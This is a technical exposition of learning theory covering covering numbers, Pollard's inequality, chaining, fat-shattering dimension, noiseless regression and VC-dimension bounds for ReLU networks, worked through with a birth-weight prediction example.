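The logarithm inside the bracket is unnecessary. Dudley's 1978 bound for yes/no functions had this factor, and Haussler removed it in 1995 (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026, *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*). Haussler's proof compares two estimates of how predictable a function's answers are.

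Take N yes/no functions from a class of VC dimension v, any two of which differ on at least a fraction ε of the points. Choose one function at random and evaluate it at m − 1 random points. Functions that agree at all these points form a group, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most $G = (em/v)^v$ groups. Two different functions in the same group differ at the next random point with probability at least ε. The variance of a yes/no value is half the probability that two independent draws of it differ. So the variance of the next value, given the previous ones, is on average at least (ε/2)(1 − G/N).

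But this variance is also at most v/m on average. That follows from a counting fact: if we join every two patterns on m points that differ at exactly one point, a class of VC dimension v has at most v joins per pattern. There are thus few cases in which m − 1 answers leave the last one open. With m = 2(v+1)/ε, the two estimates together give 1 − G/N ≤ v/(v+1), and hence

$$N \le (v+1)\,G \le e(v+1)\left(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon}\right)^{v}.$$

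To carry this over to real-valued functions, we apply it to the regions under their graphs. At a random sample point and a random threshold from [0, B], the regions under f and g differ with probability $\rho_1(f,g)/B$. So we replace ε by ε/B and v by d:

$$M(\varepsilon) \le e(d+1)\left(\frac{2eB}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}.$$

In the example, this gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ functions. The bound doesn't depend on m or on the distribution. It has the same form as $(B/\varepsilon)^d$, the number of cells of side ε in a d-dimensional cube of side B. For covering, a class of pseudo-dimension d is therefore about as large as a d-dimensional cube, however many parameters describe the class.

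We can also cover the class in maximum distance, using only the Sauer–Shelah lemma. At each of the m sample points, place thresholds at ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on up to B. This makes at most mB/ε point–threshold pairs, on which the class has at most

$$\left(\frac{emB}{\varepsilon d}\right)^{d}$$

patterns. Two functions with the same pattern have outputs in the same interval of length ε at every sample point, so one function per pattern makes an ε-cover. Anthony and Bartlett give the same bound. It grows with m because the cover has to be accurate at every point. In the example with m = 1,000, it is about 2 × 10³⁴. For average losses, the average distance is enough.

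### Symmetrisation and Pollard's inequality

Let $\mathcal G$ be a class of functions g with values in [0, B], evaluated at independent examples $z_1, \dots, z_m$. In the form given by *Least Squares Wavelet-based Estimation for Additive Regression Models using Non Equally-Spaced Designs* (2018), Pollard's inequality is

$$P\left(\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\Big|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g(z_i)-\mathbb E\,g(z)\Big|>\varepsilon\right)\le 8\;\mathbb E\big[N(\varepsilon/8)\big]\;e^{-m\varepsilon^2/(128B^2)},$$

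where N is the covering number of $\mathcal G$ in average distance on the sample. The constants come from three steps.

1. As in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof, we compare the real sample with a second, imaginary one instead of with the mean. This reduces the difference to detect from ε to ε/2, costs a factor of 2 and requires m ≥ 2B²/ε².
2. The i-th examples of the two samples are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them does not change any probability. We can therefore give each difference $g(z_i) - g(z_i')$ a random sign $\sigma_i = \pm 1$. If the signed differences average more than ε/2 in size, then the signed values on at least one of the samples average more than ε/4. This costs another factor of 2, and leaves only $\frac1m\sum\sigma_i g(z_i)$ to control.
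3. We now hold the sample fixed, so that only the signs are random, and take an ε/8-cover. If the signed average of g exceeds ε/4, that of the nearest function in the cover exceeds ε/8. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/(128B^2)}$ for each function in the cover, and the union bound multiplies it by N(ε/8).

The first two steps are known as symmetrisation. They replace the unknown mean, which depends on the whole distribution, with random signs on the sample, so a cover on the sample points suffices.

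### From predictions to losses

To bound the generalisation gap, we apply Pollard's inequality to the losses $\ell(f(x), y)$, but so far we have only covered the predictions f(x). One option is to bound the pseudo-dimension of the loss class directly. Haussler shows that it equals d if, for each y, the loss either always rises or always falls with the prediction. Absolute loss does neither, and the pseudo-dimension of the loss class can then exceed d. For example, constant predictions have pseudo-dimension 1, but their absolute losses have pseudo-dimension at least 2. If two babies have recorded weights 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss threshold is 0.15 for each, then predicting 0 for both gives losses above both thresholds, predicting 0.5 gives losses above neither, predicting 0.6 exceeds only the first threshold, and predicting 0.4 exceeds only the second.

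Covers avoid this difficulty. If changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most λ times that amount, then λ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. Every ε/λ-cover of the predictions then yields an ε-cover of the losses, a step that *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) combines with Pollard's inequality in the same way. Absolute loss has λ = 1. For squared loss with predictions and targets in [0, B],

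$$\big|(f-y)^2-(g-y)^2\big| = |f-g|\,|f+g-2y| \le 2B\,|f-g|,$$

so λ = 2B, and the losses themselves range up to B².

For absolute loss, we insert Haussler's bound into Pollard's inequality and require the right-hand side to be at most δ. Every gap in the class is then at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$m \ge \frac{128B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d\ln\frac{16eB}{\varepsilon}+\ln\big(e(d+1)\big)+\ln\frac8\delta\right).$$

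This sample size is of order $\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(d\log\frac B\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\big)$. It is sufficient but not always necessary. For example, the class of non-decreasing functions on the line with a common bound has infinite pseudo-dimension, yet its empirical means converge uniformly to their expectations.

Quadratic formulas in the three ultrasound measurements have pseudo-dimension 10, and clipping them to [0,1] does not raise it. With ε = 0.1, which is 500 grams, and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the bracket are about 60.8, 3.4 and 5.1, and the factor in front is 12,800. The sample-size bound therefore requires about 886,000 births. For a single formula fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires 185.

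Most of this excess comes from the constants. The factor in front is 256 times the corresponding factor in the finite-class formula, because the proof divides ε by 8 and signed values have twice the range. Haussler's 1992 version of the inequality covers both samples together, which reduces the 128 to 64. That version requires about 588,000 births even with the older packing bound. Haussler thought the constants in such bounds were too large for practical estimates of sample size.

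If the empirical and true risks differ by at most ε for every function in the class, empirical risk minimisation has an excess risk of at most 2ε. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 500 grams, we therefore need differences of at most 250 grams, for which Pollard's constants give a sample size of about 3.9 million births. Halving ε multiplies the sample size by slightly more than four, because the bound contains log(B/ε) as well as 1/ε².

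### Chaining

We can remove that logarithm by using many covers instead of one. The quantity to control is the Rademacher complexity, which is the average over random signs of the best correlation that any function in the class achieves with them:

$$\mathrm{Rad} = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

If a class can take any values in [0,1] on the sample, the function that best matches the signs is 1 where the sign is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the complexity is ½ for every m. The class of constants in [0,1] has complexity of about 0.4/√m, because its functions must take the same value at every point, and the best choice is 1 when positive signs outnumber negative ones and 0 otherwise.

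By symmetrisation, the expected value of the largest gap $R(f) - \hat R(f)$ in the class is at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses. Replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most B/m, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the gap exceeds its expected value by at most $B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a finite set of N functions whose root-mean-square size on the sample is at most r, Massart's lemma gives Rad ≤ $r\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$. With a single cover, we would use r = B and take N to be the size of the whole cover. A cover fine enough to keep the approximation error near B√(d/m) has a log-size of order d log(m/d), so the lemma's bound is of order $B\sqrt{d\log(m/d)/m}$, which again contains a logarithmic factor.

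Chaining approximates each function with increasing accuracy. It starts from the constant B/2, which is within B/2 of every function in the class, and continues with covers of radius B/4, B/8, B/16 and so on in root-mean-square distance. Each function is then the sum of the constant and the steps, which are the differences between successive approximations. By the triangle inequality, a step into a cover of radius r has size at most 3r, so Massart's lemma applies with 3r in place of B. This smaller bound helps offset the large number of functions in the fine covers.

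Haussler's bound supplies the sizes. Since $|f-g|^2 \le B|f-g|$, a packing at average distance r²/B covers the class within root-mean-square distance r. Each halving of r therefore adds only 2d ln 2 to the logarithm of the cover's size. At the i-th level, the step size is proportional to $B2^{-i}$ and the square root in Massart's lemma to at most $\sqrt{di/m}$. The sum of $2^{-i}\sqrt i$ over all levels is finite, so

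$$\mathrm{Rad} \le C\,B\sqrt{\frac dm}$$

for a constant C, and a sample of order $\frac{B^2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(d+\log\frac1\delta\big)$ is enough. For clipped quadratics, adding up the levels gives Rad ≤ 19.7/√m. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 166,000 births then suffice to keep all gaps within 500 grams in both directions, less than a fifth of the number from Pollard's inequality. Alon and colleagues credit the corresponding result for yes/no functions to the combined work of Dudley, Haussler and Michel Talagrand. Yes/no functions are a special case of real-valued ones, so the lower bound for them shows that no bound in terms of d, ε and δ alone can have a better order.

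There is a shorter route for anyone willing to take the yes/no result as given. A number in [0, B] equals the length of the set of thresholds below it, so

$$f(x) = \int_0^B \mathbf 1\{f(x)>t\}\,dt.$$

The error in the sample average of f is therefore at most the integral, over t, of the errors for the yes/no functions "f(x) > t". At each t, these functions have VC dimension at most d, and their largest error is of order √(d/m) on average. Integrating over t gives a bound of order B√(d/m). *Geometrically Constrained Learning II* (2026) has a variant of this proof that rounds outputs to a grid and takes a union bound over the grid's thresholds.

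### Faster rates for squared loss

Both routes give an excess risk bound of order √(d/m), often called the slow rate. Empirical risks fluctuate by about 1/√m, but empirical risk minimisation only compares functions, so the fluctuations they share cancel. For example, the excess risk falls like 1/m when we predict y by a constant under squared loss. The empirical minimiser is then the sample mean, and its excess risk is its squared distance from the true mean, which on average equals Var(y)/m.

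The same effect occurs in larger classes that contain the regression function f*, which gives the average of y for each x. The excess loss of f on one example is $(f(x)-y)^2-(f^*(x)-y)^2$, and its mean is the excess risk, $r = \mathbb E(f(x)-f^*(x))^2$. By the Lipschitz inequality for squared loss, the absolute value of the excess loss is at most 2B|f(x) − f*(x)|. Its variance is therefore at most 4B²r, so the comparison between f and f* becomes less noisy as f approaches f*.

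Write Λ = d log m + log(1/δ) for the cost of the cover and the union bound. A sample average of excess losses with variance 4B²r strays from its mean by about $B\sqrt{r\Lambda/m}$, up to a constant and a smaller term. The empirical minimiser's average excess loss on the sample is at most zero, so its true excess risk r cannot be larger than this deviation. Solving $r \le B\sqrt{r\Lambda/m}$ gives

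$$r \le \frac{B^2\Lambda}{m},$$

which for fixed B and δ is of order d log(m)/m.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with an inequality. When B = 1, the special case we need, the probability that the empirical minimiser's excess risk is at least 2α is at most $14\,N(\alpha/40)\,e^{-\alpha m/2568}$. The exponent is linear in α, whereas Pollard's is quadratic in ε. *Optimal rates of convergence for convex set estimation from support functions* (2011) uses a similar bound, with an exponent linear in the squared error, to estimate the shape of a convex set.

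The constants are large enough to hide the advantage at first. Take d = 10 and δ = 0.05 again, with squared loss:

| Excess risk | Typical distance from f* | Examples, from Pollard's inequality | Examples, from the fast-rate inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 kg | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| 0.01 | 500 g | 543 million | 59 million |

The fast rate depends on both the loss and the class. Suppose y is 1 with probability ½ + η or ½ − η, and we don't know which. Under absolute loss, the best constant is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and choosing the wrong one gives an excess risk of 2η. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1/η² examples, so the excess risk can fall no faster than 1/√m. The same limit applies to squared loss if the class contains only the constants 0 and 1. If we add all the constants in between, the class contains the regression function and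 the fast rate is possible again.

### Dependent examples, unbounded outputs and inexact minimisers

Swapping examples in symmetrisation requires them to be independent. If a hospital's database contains every birth ten times, m is ten times as large, but the copies have to be swapped together, so the bound holds only with the number of distinct births in place of m. Dependence that fades over time weakens the bound less. In online prediction, where each input may depend on everything that came before, covers on a fixed sample are not enough. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari replaced them with sequential covering numbers, which account for every path the inputs might take. *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma* (2026) addresses the counterpart of Haussler's bound in that setting.

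Without a bound on the outputs, the empirical average can be far from the mean even for a class with a single function, which has pseudo-dimension 0. Let f equal 1/p on an event of probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, but with probability $(1-p)^m$ no sample point falls in the event and the empirical average is 0. For any given m, a small enough p makes this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

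If the targets lie in [0, B], clipping the predictions to the same interval keeps the absolute and squared losses bounded and never increases them. Unbounded targets are harder. *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (2022) proves a uniform law of large numbers when the envelope, the smallest function that bounds the absolute value of every function in the class, has a finite mean. The proof cuts all functions off where the envelope exceeds some level. The part removed contributes little to any mean if the level is high, and the bounded theory handles the rest, provided that the logarithm of the covering number grows more slowly than m. The law guarantees convergence but gives no sample size that works for every distribution, because the envelope's mean may depend on arbitrarily rare events. Ghosh and colleagues instead let the cut-off level rise with the amount of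 data, slowly enough that its square times the error rate still tends to zero.

Training a network rarely finds the exact empirical minimiser. If the function it returns has an empirical risk within η of the minimum, the slow-rate guarantee becomes R(f) ≤ R(f*) + 2ε + η, where f* is now the best function in the class. In the fast-rate inequality, the excess risk is below 2α + 2η, so the fast rate holds only if η also shrinks like d log(m)/m. We usually don't know η for a network, because we don't know the smallest empirical risk its architecture allows. But the bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk does not involve η, and it applies to whatever function training returns.

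## Fat-shattering dimension: complexity at a chosen scale

For yes/no functions, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for learning. For real-valued functions with bounded outputs, a finite pseudo-dimension is sufficient but, as the non-decreasing functions showed, not necessary. *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (Alon, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) gives a simpler example, the class of all functions on the positive integers whose value at x lies between 0 and $e^{-x}$. With thresholds at $e^{-x}/2$, this class pseudo-shatters every finite set, because each function can take the value 0 or $e^{-x}$ at each point independently. Yet its sample averages converge uniformly to their expectations. From x = 6 onwards no value exceeds 0.0025, so those points hardly affect any average, and every sample average is close to its expectation once the sample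 frequencies of the first five points are close to their probabilities.

The pseudo-dimension counts even these tiny differences, which should not matter if we only want an error of 0.05.

### Shattering with a margin

A class γ-shatters the points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if there are thresholds $t_1, \dots, t_n$ such that, for each pattern b of zeros and ones, some function $f_b$ in the class satisfies

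$$f_b(x_i) \ge t_i + \gamma \;\text{ if } b_i = 1, \qquad f_b(x_i) \le t_i - \gamma \;\text{ if } b_i = 0.$$

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma$, is the size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters. Kearns and Schapire introduced it in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts* for problems such as weather prediction, where the same measurements can precede rain on one day and sunshine on another. Some papers require a margin of γ/2 on each side, so their γ is twice the one used here.

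A class that γ-shatters a set also pseudo-shatters it with the same thresholds, since an output of at least $t_i + \gamma$ exceeds $t_i$ and an output of at most $t_i - \gamma$ does not. So $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma$ is at most the pseudo-dimension d. As γ shrinks to zero, $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma$ never decreases, and its limit is d. To see this, take $2^n$ functions that pseudo-shatter n points. At each point there is a gap between their outputs above the threshold and the rest, so if we move the threshold to the middle of the gap, the functions γ-shatter the points for all small enough γ.

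In the example, the class γ-shatters exactly the points where $e^{-x} \ge 2\gamma$. Its fat-shattering dimension is ln(1/(2γ)) rounded down, which is 2 at γ = 0.05 and only 6 at γ = 0.0005.

### Three classes

Consider the non-decreasing functions from the line to [0,1], whose pseudo-dimension is infinite. Suppose they γ-shatter n points in increasing order. For the pattern "above at $x_i$, below at $x_{i+1}$", some function satisfies

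$$t_i + \gamma \le f(x_i) \le f(x_{i+1}) \le t_{i+1} - \gamma,$$

so neighbouring thresholds are at least 2γ apart. All thresholds lie between γ and 1 − γ, because the outputs stay in [0,1]. This leaves room for at most 1/(2γ) points. The thresholds γ, 3γ, 5γ and so on, with outputs $t_i \pm \gamma$, reach that number. At γ = 0.05, which is 250 grams in the birth-weight problem, the dimension is 10.

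A function on [0,1] with Lipschitz constant Λ changes by at most Λ|x − x′| between inputs x and x′. The class of such functions pseudo-shatters any finite set of points. To see this, set every threshold to ½ and choose a function that goes above or below ½ at each point as required, by amounts small enough to respect the limit on the slope. The pseudo-dimension is therefore infinite. The VC dimension of the yes/no rules "f(x) > ½" is also infinite, whereas it is finite for non-decreasing functions.

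Requiring a margin γ sets a minimum height for the function's oscillations. If two shattered points have thresholds t ≤ t′, some function in the class must lie at least γ below t at the first point and at least γ above t′ at the second. It must therefore rise by at least 2γ between them, and a Λ-Lipschitz function needs a distance of at least 2γ/Λ to do so. The unit interval can contain at most Λ/(2γ) + 1 such points, and evenly spaced points achieve this bound, rounded down to an integer. With Λ = 2 and γ = 0.05, the fat-shattering dimension is 21.

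If there are k inputs in [0,1] and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the same spacing allows $21^k$ points. This gives 9,261 points for three inputs and about 1.7 × 10¹³ for ten, so a limit on the slope is a weak restriction when there are many inputs.

Linear functions $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$ behave very differently if we limit the length of w to ω and the length of x to r. Suppose they γ-shatter n points. For any signs $\sigma_i = \pm 1$, let w be the weights for the pattern σ and w′ the weights for the opposite pattern. Adding up the n margins for each pattern, and then adding the two sums, makes the thresholds cancel:

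$$2n\gamma \;\le\; \Big\langle w - w',\, \sum_i \sigma_i x_i \Big\rangle \;\le\; 2\omega\,\Big\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\Big\| .$$

But with random signs, the average of $\|\sum_i \sigma_i x_i\|^2$ is $\sum_i \|x_i\|^2 \le nr^2$, so for some choice of signs the sum has length at most r√n. Hence

$$n \le \left(\frac{\omega r}{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

The bound (ωr/γ)² does not depend on the number of inputs, k. Orthogonal points of length r attain it when k is large enough, so the fat-shattering dimension is the smaller of k and (ωr/γ)² rounded down. For ω = r = 1 and γ = 0.05, the dimension is at most 400 even with a million inputs, while the pseudo-dimension is then a million.

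### The characterisation of uniform convergence

Alon and colleagues (1997) proved that a class of functions with bounded outputs has uniform convergence, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution, exactly when $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma$ is finite for every γ > 0.

To see why finiteness is necessary, suppose the class γ-shatters N points, with N much larger than the sample size m, and let the distribution be uniform on them. For any sample, the class contains a function that is low on the sampled points and high on the rest, and another that does the reverse. If all thresholds were equal, each function's true mean would be nearly 2γ away from its sample average. Unequal thresholds can shrink one gap, but they widen the other by as much, so at least one gap is 2γ(1 − m/N) or more. If the class γ-shatters arbitrarily large sets, no amount of data can guarantee gaps below 2γ.

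For sufficiency, we need a cover. Using $d_\varepsilon$ for the fat-shattering dimension at scale ε/4, and taking outputs in [0,1], the 1997 bound on the covering number in maximum distance is

$$N(\varepsilon) \le 2\left(\frac{4m}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{d_\varepsilon \log_2\left(2em/(d_\varepsilon\varepsilon)\right)} .$$

The corresponding bound from the pseudo-dimension, $(em/(\varepsilon d))^d$, has no logarithm in the exponent. In the earlier example, with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and m = 1,000, it gave about 2 × 10³⁴ functions, whereas a fat-shattering dimension of 10 gives about 10⁶⁹⁵. Sample sizes depend on the logarithm of the covering number, and that logarithm is about twenty times larger with the fat-shattering bound.

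The extra logarithm comes from the proof's counting argument. The proof rounds outputs to a grid of b values, roughly 2/ε of them, and takes a family of functions in which every two differ by at least two grid steps at some point. It then splits the family into pairs. There are only m points and fewer than b² pairs of values, so many of these pairs of functions differ at the same point and take the same two values there. This gives two subfamilies, one low and one high at that point, each smaller than the original family by a factor of mb². If both subfamilies shatter a set with the same thresholds, the whole family also shatters that set with the extra point added. So each time the family grows by a factor of mb², the number of shattered sets (counted with their thresholds) at least doubles. If the dimension allows at most y such sets, the family has at most about $(mb^2)^{\log_2 y}$ members.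 The corresponding bound in the Sauer–Shelah lemma is the number of shattered sets.

Alon and colleagues conjectured that the logarithm of the covering number grows only like log m, not log² m, when the dimension is finite at every scale. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proved this, with a constant that depends on the class and on ε. It also showed that growth close to log² m is sometimes unavoidable if the dimension is finite only at coarse scales.

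Kearns and Schapire had shown that learning probabilistic concepts requires a finite dimension at every scale, but had left open whether this condition is sufficient. The theorem's uniform convergence guarantee implies that it is, even when the class does not contain the true regression function.

### Sharper sample sizes

If we know only that $\mathrm{fat}_\gamma = d_\gamma$ at one scale γ, the argument with N points shows that we cannot in general guarantee a gap below 2γ. The 1997 proof guaranteed a gap of 24γ. Bartlett and Long came within a factor of two of the optimum in *Prediction, Learning, Uniform Convergence, and Scale-sensitive Dimensions* (1998, with a corrected proof in 2023).

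Others reduced the logarithmic factors. Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin found a cover in root-mean-square distance whose log-size is of order $d_\gamma\log(1/\gamma)$, independent of m. This bound has the same form as Haussler's. *Differentially Private Nonparametric Regression Under a Growth Condition* (2021) uses Mendelson and Vershynin's bound to derive a sample size with a single logarithm. In *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*, Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023) used chaining to remove that logarithm too, but they did not estimate the constants.

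| Result | Guaranteed gap | Factor multiplying $d_\gamma$ in the sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Alon and colleagues, 1997 | 24γ | log²($d_\gamma$/γ) |
| Bartlett and Long, 1998 | just over 4γ | log²(1/γ) |
| Mendelson and Vershynin, 2003 | a constant times γ | log(1/γ) |
| Colomboni and colleagues, 2023 | a constant times γ | constant |
| Aiyer and colleagues, May 2026 | 2γ + ε | several logarithms |
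| Alon and colleagues, October 2026 | 2γ + ε | constant |

The last result needs a sample of order $(d_\gamma + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, and Alon and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. Earlier proofs lost a factor of two by bounding packings and then converting them to covers. Both 2026 papers build the cover directly. Suppose a function g is within γ + s of every f in some group. For each f, we mark the points where f is at least γ above g and those where it is at least γ below. If these marks shattered a set, the class would γ-shatter it with g as the threshold. The marks therefore have VC dimension at most $d_\gamma$, and a limited list of corrections is enough for the whole group. Moving g by s/2 toward f at the marked points, and by s/2 in either direction elsewhere, halves the excess s. Repeating this brings the radius as close to γ as we like.

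This sample size is optimal when we know the dimension at only one scale, but a particular class can need far fewer examples. For non-decreasing functions and a total gap of ε, it is of order 1/ε³, since the dimension grows like 1/ε. But a non-decreasing function exceeds any given threshold on a half-line. By the earlier argument that integrates over thresholds, no sample average can therefore be off by more than the largest error in the sample frequency of a half-line. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, 738 examples keep that error within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the same number that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single function. For linear functions with bounded weights, the one-scale bound is of order 1/ε⁴, but the random-sign calculation above bounds their Rademacher complexity by ωr/√m, which gives a sample size of order 1/ε².

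### Regression without noise

The need for a finite fat-shattering dimension depends on noise in the labels. If y = h(x) exactly for some unknown h in the class, learning can succeed without uniform convergence. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, illustrate this with a class from the 1990s. Divide the inputs into n cells, numbered from 0, and give each function its own binary digits $b_0, \dots, b_{n-1}$. Its value on cell j is

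$$\tfrac34\, b_j + \tfrac18 \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} b_k 2^{-k} .$$

The sum contributes less than ¼, so the output is at least ¾ when $b_j = 1$ and below ¼ when $b_j = 0$. The class therefore shatters n points, one per cell, with a margin of ¼. But the sum also encodes all n digits, so one exact label identifies the function. For the digits 1, 0, 1 the outputs are 0.90625, 0.15625 and 0.90625, and any one of them determines the other two. Noise larger than the final digit's contribution to the sum would make this impossible.

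Attias and colleagues identify two dimensions that replace the fat-shattering dimension in the noiseless case. One of them, the γ-graph dimension, is the largest number of points at which functions in the class can, in every combination, either match some fixed function exactly or differ from it by more than γ. It is finite for every γ if and only if every procedure that returns a function in the class fitting the data perfectly learns the class. In the example it is at most 1, because no two functions in the class agree at any point.

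Some classes are learnable even though such a procedure can fail on them. The γ-one-inclusion-graph dimension determines whether any procedure can learn a class. Take n points, hide the label of one, and consider all the values that functions in the class could take there given the other n − 1 labels. A prediction rule picks one of these values in each case. The dimension is the largest n for which there are n points and a finite set of labellings such that every rule errs by more than γ at over a third of the points for at least one labelling. If the dimension is finite, some rule therefore predicts to within γ about two-thirds of the time. Attias and colleagues combine many such predictions through a weighted median to get an accurate rule.

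A median can also help with procedures that fit the data perfectly. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (*The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, 2026) train three perfectly fitting functions on separate samples and predict with the middle of their three values, which errs by more than γ only where at least two of the functions do. Keeping such errors to at most a fraction ε of inputs takes on the order of $g_\gamma/\varepsilon$ examples, where $g_\gamma$ is the γ-graph dimension. For some classes, any procedure that returns a single member of the class needs an additional factor of log(1/ε). They also construct a class with infinite γ-graph dimension but γ-one-inclusion-graph dimension 3. This class is learnable, but not by any average or median of finitely many of its members.

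When noiseless examples arrive one at a time in an order chosen by an adversary, the natural measure of a learner's performance is its total error over all rounds. Attias and colleagues define another dimension that determines the smallest achievable total error to within a factor of two, and *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) applies it to losses other than absolute error.

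### Choosing a measure

The pseudo-dimension is the better tool for a class with a moderate number of parameters and no useful limit on their magnitude. It is a single number that applies at every accuracy, and multiplying all outputs by ten leaves it unchanged. The fat-shattering dimension depends on the scale of the outputs, because multiplying them by ten also makes the margins ten times wider. It is therefore useful when we know a limit on slopes or weights and can tolerate a coarse error, and we need it when the pseudo-dimension is infinite.

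For linear functions with 1,000 inputs and ωr = 1, the changeover is at γ ≈ 0.032. At γ = 0.05 the fat-shattering dimension is 400, well below the pseudo-dimension of 1,000. At γ = 0.01 the formula (ωr/γ)² gives 10,000, but the dimension cannot exceed the number of inputs, so the limit on the weights no longer reduces it.

The dimensions for noiseless regression are harder to use. Attias and colleagues say that bounding the one-inclusion-graph dimension for interesting function families is an important but non-trivial problem. Neither that dimension nor the graph dimension gives any guarantee when the labels are noisy.

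## Feedforward networks with piecewise linear units

The pseudo-dimension suits ReLU networks well because they have finitely many parameters and no limit on the size of their weights. For affine functions, it equals the number of parameters. For ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, it can grow to about the order of WL log W, but no higher. Bartlett and colleagues proved both the upper and lower bounds in their paper on nearly tight bounds, whose journal version appeared in 2019. The proofs below concern the VC dimension of the signs of the networks' outputs. Lower bounds on that dimension also hold for the pseudo-dimension, and upper bounds carry over if we treat the threshold as an extra input, which adds one parameter.

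### Cutting up the space of weights

To bound the VC dimension from above, we fix m inputs and count the yes/no patterns the network can produce on them as its weights vary. If there are fewer than $2^m$ patterns, the network does not shatter these inputs. Since the inputs are fixed, each output is a function of the weights alone, so we can work entirely in the W-dimensional space of weights.

Take the network with a single ReLU from the counterexample on VC and pseudo-dimension, $f(x) = w\max(0, vx+u) + b$, at the points 1, 2 and 3. The ReLU is on at x if vx + u > 0. The lines v + u = 0, 2v + u = 0 and 3v + u = 0 all pass through the origin of the (u, v) plane and cut it into six sectors. The ReLU is on nowhere, at 3 only, at 2 and 3, everywhere, at 1 and 2, or at 1 only. Within a sector these states do not change, so each output is a polynomial in the weights. In the sector where the ReLU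 is on at 2 and 3, for example, the outputs are

$$b, \qquad 2wv + wu + b, \qquad 3wv + wu + b .$$

The yes/no patterns in that sector are the sign patterns of three polynomials of degree at most 2. If we can bound the number of patterns in each sector, adding the bounds for the six sectors gives a bound for the whole network.

For a deeper network we repeat the cutting layer by layer. Call the weighted sum plus bias that enters a unit its net input.

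1. In the first layer, the net input of each unit at each sample point is an affine function of the first-layer weights. The signs of these expressions divide the space of weights into regions.
2. Inside a region, every first-layer unit outputs either 0 or its net input. The second layer multiplies these outputs by new weights and adds them up, so its net inputs are polynomials of degree at most 2. Their signs cut the region into smaller ones.
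3. Each further layer multiplies by one more set of weights. The net inputs of layer i therefore have degree at most i, and they involve only the weights of layers 1 to i.
4. Once we have cut along the signs of all hidden units, the network's output at each sample point is, on every region, a polynomial of degree at most L in the W weights.

### Warren's lemma

The argument now needs a limit on the number of sign patterns that a set of polynomials can have. In one variable this is easy. A polynomial of degree q that is not zero everywhere has at most q roots, so M of them cut the line into at most Mq + 1 intervals on which no sign changes. Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, extended this to several variables for a problem in approximation theory. In the slightly sharper form that later authors use, M polynomials of degree at most q in n ≤ M variables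 have at most

$$2\left(\frac{2eMq}{n}\right)^{n}$$

patterns of positive and non-positive signs. This resembles the Sauer–Shelah lemma, with the number of variables in place of the VC dimension. For fixed n the count grows polynomially in M, although M functions could in principle have $2^M$ patterns.

For the three lines in the (u, v) plane, M = 3, q = 1 and n = 2, so the lemma allows up to 133 patterns, but only six occur. The lemma does not apply to the family sin(ax), because sin(ax) has infinitely many roots as a function of the weight a.

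### The upper bound

Let layer i have $U_i$ units, with the output as the only unit of layer L, and let $W_i$ be the number of parameters in layers 1 to i. In each existing region, cutting along layer i involves $mU_i$ polynomials of degree at most i in $W_i$ variables. Multiplying Warren's bounds over all layers, and including the signs of the output, shows that the number of yes/no patterns on m ≥ W points is at most

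$$\prod_{i=1}^{L} 2\left(\frac{2em\,i\,U_i}{W_i}\right)^{W_i} \le\; 2^L\left(\frac{2emR}{S}\right)^{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^L W_i, \quad R = \sum_{i=1}^L i\,U_i .$$

The inequality is the weighted form of the rule that a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. To shatter m points, the network must produce $2^m$ patterns. For large m that is more than the right-hand side allows, and solving for m gives

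$$\mathrm{VC} \;\le\; L + S\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big),$$

provided 2eR is at least 16. Since S is at most WL, the bound is of order WL log W. A cruder version of the pattern count, $(4eLm)^{LW}$, is easier to remember, and *Approximation and Learnability Via Networks with Finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (2025) uses it to show that ReLU networks cannot come close to most functions on a large enough finite set.

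For the network with one ReLU, S = 2 + 4 = 6 and R = 1 + 2 = 3, so the bound is 44, while the network's actual VC dimension is 2.

Bartlett and colleagues call S/W the effective depth. A weight in layer i enters the polynomials of layer i and of every later layer, so it contributes L − i + 1 to S. The effective depth is therefore near L if most weights sit close to the input, (L + 1)/2 if every layer has equally many, and near 1 if most sit close to the output. This suggests that a weight near the input adds more to the dimension than one near the output. An upper bound alone cannot prove that, but the networks that come closest to the bound do have most of their weights in the first layer.

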